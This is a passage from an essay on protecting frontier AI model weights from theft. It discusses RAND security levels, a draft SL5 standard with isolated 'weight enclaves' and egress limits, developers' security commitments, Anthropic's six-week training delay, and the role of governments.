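- The intruder can change the limit. RAND and the draft standard therefore want hardware to enforce it.
- An employee carries the weights out on a disk, or a less protected copy exists on another network.
- The model is small. If the company also serves a compressed 35 GB version of the 140 GB model, that version could leave in under eight hours at 10 megabits per second. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the method depends on the model being much larger than the outputs it has to send.
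- The thief wants a training method rather than a model, since a few lines of code can pass through any limit.

### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of what is publicly known, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", small groups of machines inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Each enclave would stay in a single building and couldn't connect directly to other enclaves. Data too large for the egress limit would travel between them on encrypted disks. The rooms would have radio shielding, interlocking doors and no wireless devices. Staff would hold all outside data, including training data, in a separate area until it passed a screening for hidden attacks, although according to the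 standard, nobody can yet screen reliably against a skilled attacker.

Under these rules a company could not offer the protected model to the public, because the network contains no systems that outsiders can reach. The standard covers only training, research and internal use. Thiergart and colleagues think this fits a future in which AI does much of AI research, so that a company earns more by using its best model internally than by serving it to customers. A company that hosts models could keep its strongest one in an enclave, but it would have to serve customers with models that it is willing to protect less well.

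RAND faced the same problem in 2024. It exempted models in public use from complete isolation and called for research on sealed hardware that would hold the weights and allow only the operations the service needs. The problem is still unsolved. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security needed most, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth.

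Even the internal version will take years. The SL5 Task Force, which produced the standard, wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. They would have to start now on the slow parts, such as shielded buildings and chips with new security features. The Institute for Security and Technology, which runs the task force, thinks that if companies continue on their current path, AI research will probably become automated before anyone reaches SL5.

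### What developers promise and where they stand

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing bandwidth and a requirement that two people approve access to weights. These measures were meant to defend against non-state attackers, and their scope excluded a state that singled out Anthropic.

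Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to keep or improve the 2025 protections. For models that could automate AI research, it also plans "moonshot" projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. For the industry, it recommends security roughly at SL4 once models can automate research or replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet that recommendation alone. If it clearly leads the field with such a model, however, it will delay development until it meets its own recommendations or no longer has a significant lead.

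The industry recommendation seems inconsistent. For models that automate research, it asks developers to show that theft would not help even the most capable states cause a catastrophe, but SL4, as RAND defines it, doesn't stop those states' top-priority operations. One commenter on *the checklist*, an essay about AI safety, argues that any AI able to speed up AI research more than fivefold needs at least SL5. That fits RAND's definitions better, since a state would probably make stealing such a model a top priority.

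OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have frameworks that call for stronger security as models become more capable. OpenAI has shown some willingness to accept delays for the sake of security, as when it postponed Astra in August 2026 and tightened its controls.

In her talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* (2025), Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was her own estimate from May 2025, not an audit, and companies may have improved since. If she was right, most of them could not have been confident of stopping a well-organised criminal group, let alone a state.

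Anthropic has promised some outside checks. Independent reviewers will comment on its risk reports when the reports cover highly capable models and the public version omits important information. A separate review, roughly once a year, will check whether the company followed its own procedures. Neither is as convincing as hiring a skilled team to try to steal the weights, which is one of RAND's requirements for SL4.

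### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the main aim was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no security incident prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees off work on more capable models.

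Six weeks is too short to build a shielded data centre or redesign a chip, but it may be long enough to remove unnecessary access, tighten egress limits and fix known weaknesses. The delay is therefore better evidence that a leading company will make sacrifices for security than that it can now keep out a state. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, and time and skilled staff are harder to replace.

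### Slower research against the harm of theft

RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it, and some SL5 measures to take years. Its experts argued most about the measures that would slow research or make collaboration harder. Thiergart thinks the strict separation of teams used in secret government programmes is too costly for AI companies, and doubts that engineers would agree to move to remote data centres.

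Protecting ideas would slow research even more than protecting weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's levels to algorithmic insights in 2026 and identified 44 ways to obtain them. Their top two levels include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They note that a company could choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas. That seems sensible, because strongly protecting a file interferes much less with daily work than strongly protecting everything employees know.

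Theft is harmful because the thief gets an expensive model for much less than it cost to train and can remove the safety training. According to RAND, the price of a single attack is a poor guide to what a state would pay, because states reuse tools they have and undisclosed security flaws they know about. This makes it harder to meet Brundage's test that stealing a model should cost much more than recreating it.

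The two sides would have to disagree about whether better security reduces the chance of theft enough to justify the delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. As a rough calculation, suppose that a theft would wipe out a lead of *L* weeks and that better security would delay work by *D* weeks. If the lead were all that mattered, the delay would be worthwhile when it reduced the chance of theft by more than *D*/*L*. For a six-week delay, this threshold is 23 percentage points with a six-month lead and 12 with a one-year lead.

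Those are large reductions to expect from six weeks of work. But the calculation leaves out the damage a thief could do with the model and the benefit of better security for every later model, both of which make the delay easier to justify. The calculation also leaves out American rivals, who are usually only a few months behind and gain from the delay whether or not anyone steals the model.

Anthropic gives that last problem as its reason for not promising SL4 unilaterally. If careful companies stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but every company can use it to wait for the others. Amodei proposes a law that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. It would remove most of the disadvantage among American companies but would not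 bind Chinese ones.

### Whether governments have to help

RAND thinks SL5 will probably need help from national security agencies. Only governments and their contractors have access to some resources that would ideally be part of the draft standard, including the strongest encryption equipment and a programme for trusted chip manufacturing. Governments also have secret intelligence about who is attacking and the legal power to investigate employees more deeply than a company can.

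Governments can also threaten the thief. The leaders and experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by states as the top priority. Partnerships between governments and companies came sixth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from several of its recommendations, including partnerships and audits. The call for deterrence is more persuasive because it would bring Irregular little obvious business.

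Government help could also slow companies down. Thiergart says American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and suggests rewarding companies that reach higher security levels with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. RAND warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations within their borders.

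The case for public money is strongest at SL5, where a company would pay for protection that mostly benefits the rest of the country. It is weak at the lower levels, because a company that can afford to train a leading model can also afford login keys, outside testing and the work of keeping fewer copies of the weights. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make less well-funded attackers more dangerous, so these measures will be worth having even if no state is interested in the weights.

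### If rivals catch up anyway

A stolen model is worth less if the thief could have built or downloaded a similar one a few months later. RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download. If Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, a successful theft gains China at most about a year.

A one-year lead could still matter a great deal. If AI begins to do most AI research, a developer with a stolen model could use it to build the next one, and the model's original developer might never regain its lead. The lead may also be longer than it looks, because companies keep some of their best models private.

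Thiergart's main reply is that strong security would still be necessary even if China had caught up completely. Two countries in a close race have more reason to sabotage each other, and a developer that lost weeks or months at the wrong moment might never recover. Restricted access, vetted staff and isolated networks protect against both theft and tampering, though egress limits protect only against theft.

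The objection is therefore a good argument against spending heavily to protect older models, but not against protecting the newest. It also makes one part of that protection easier, because if a model stays ahead for just a year, an egress limit only has to make copying the weights take longer than a year.
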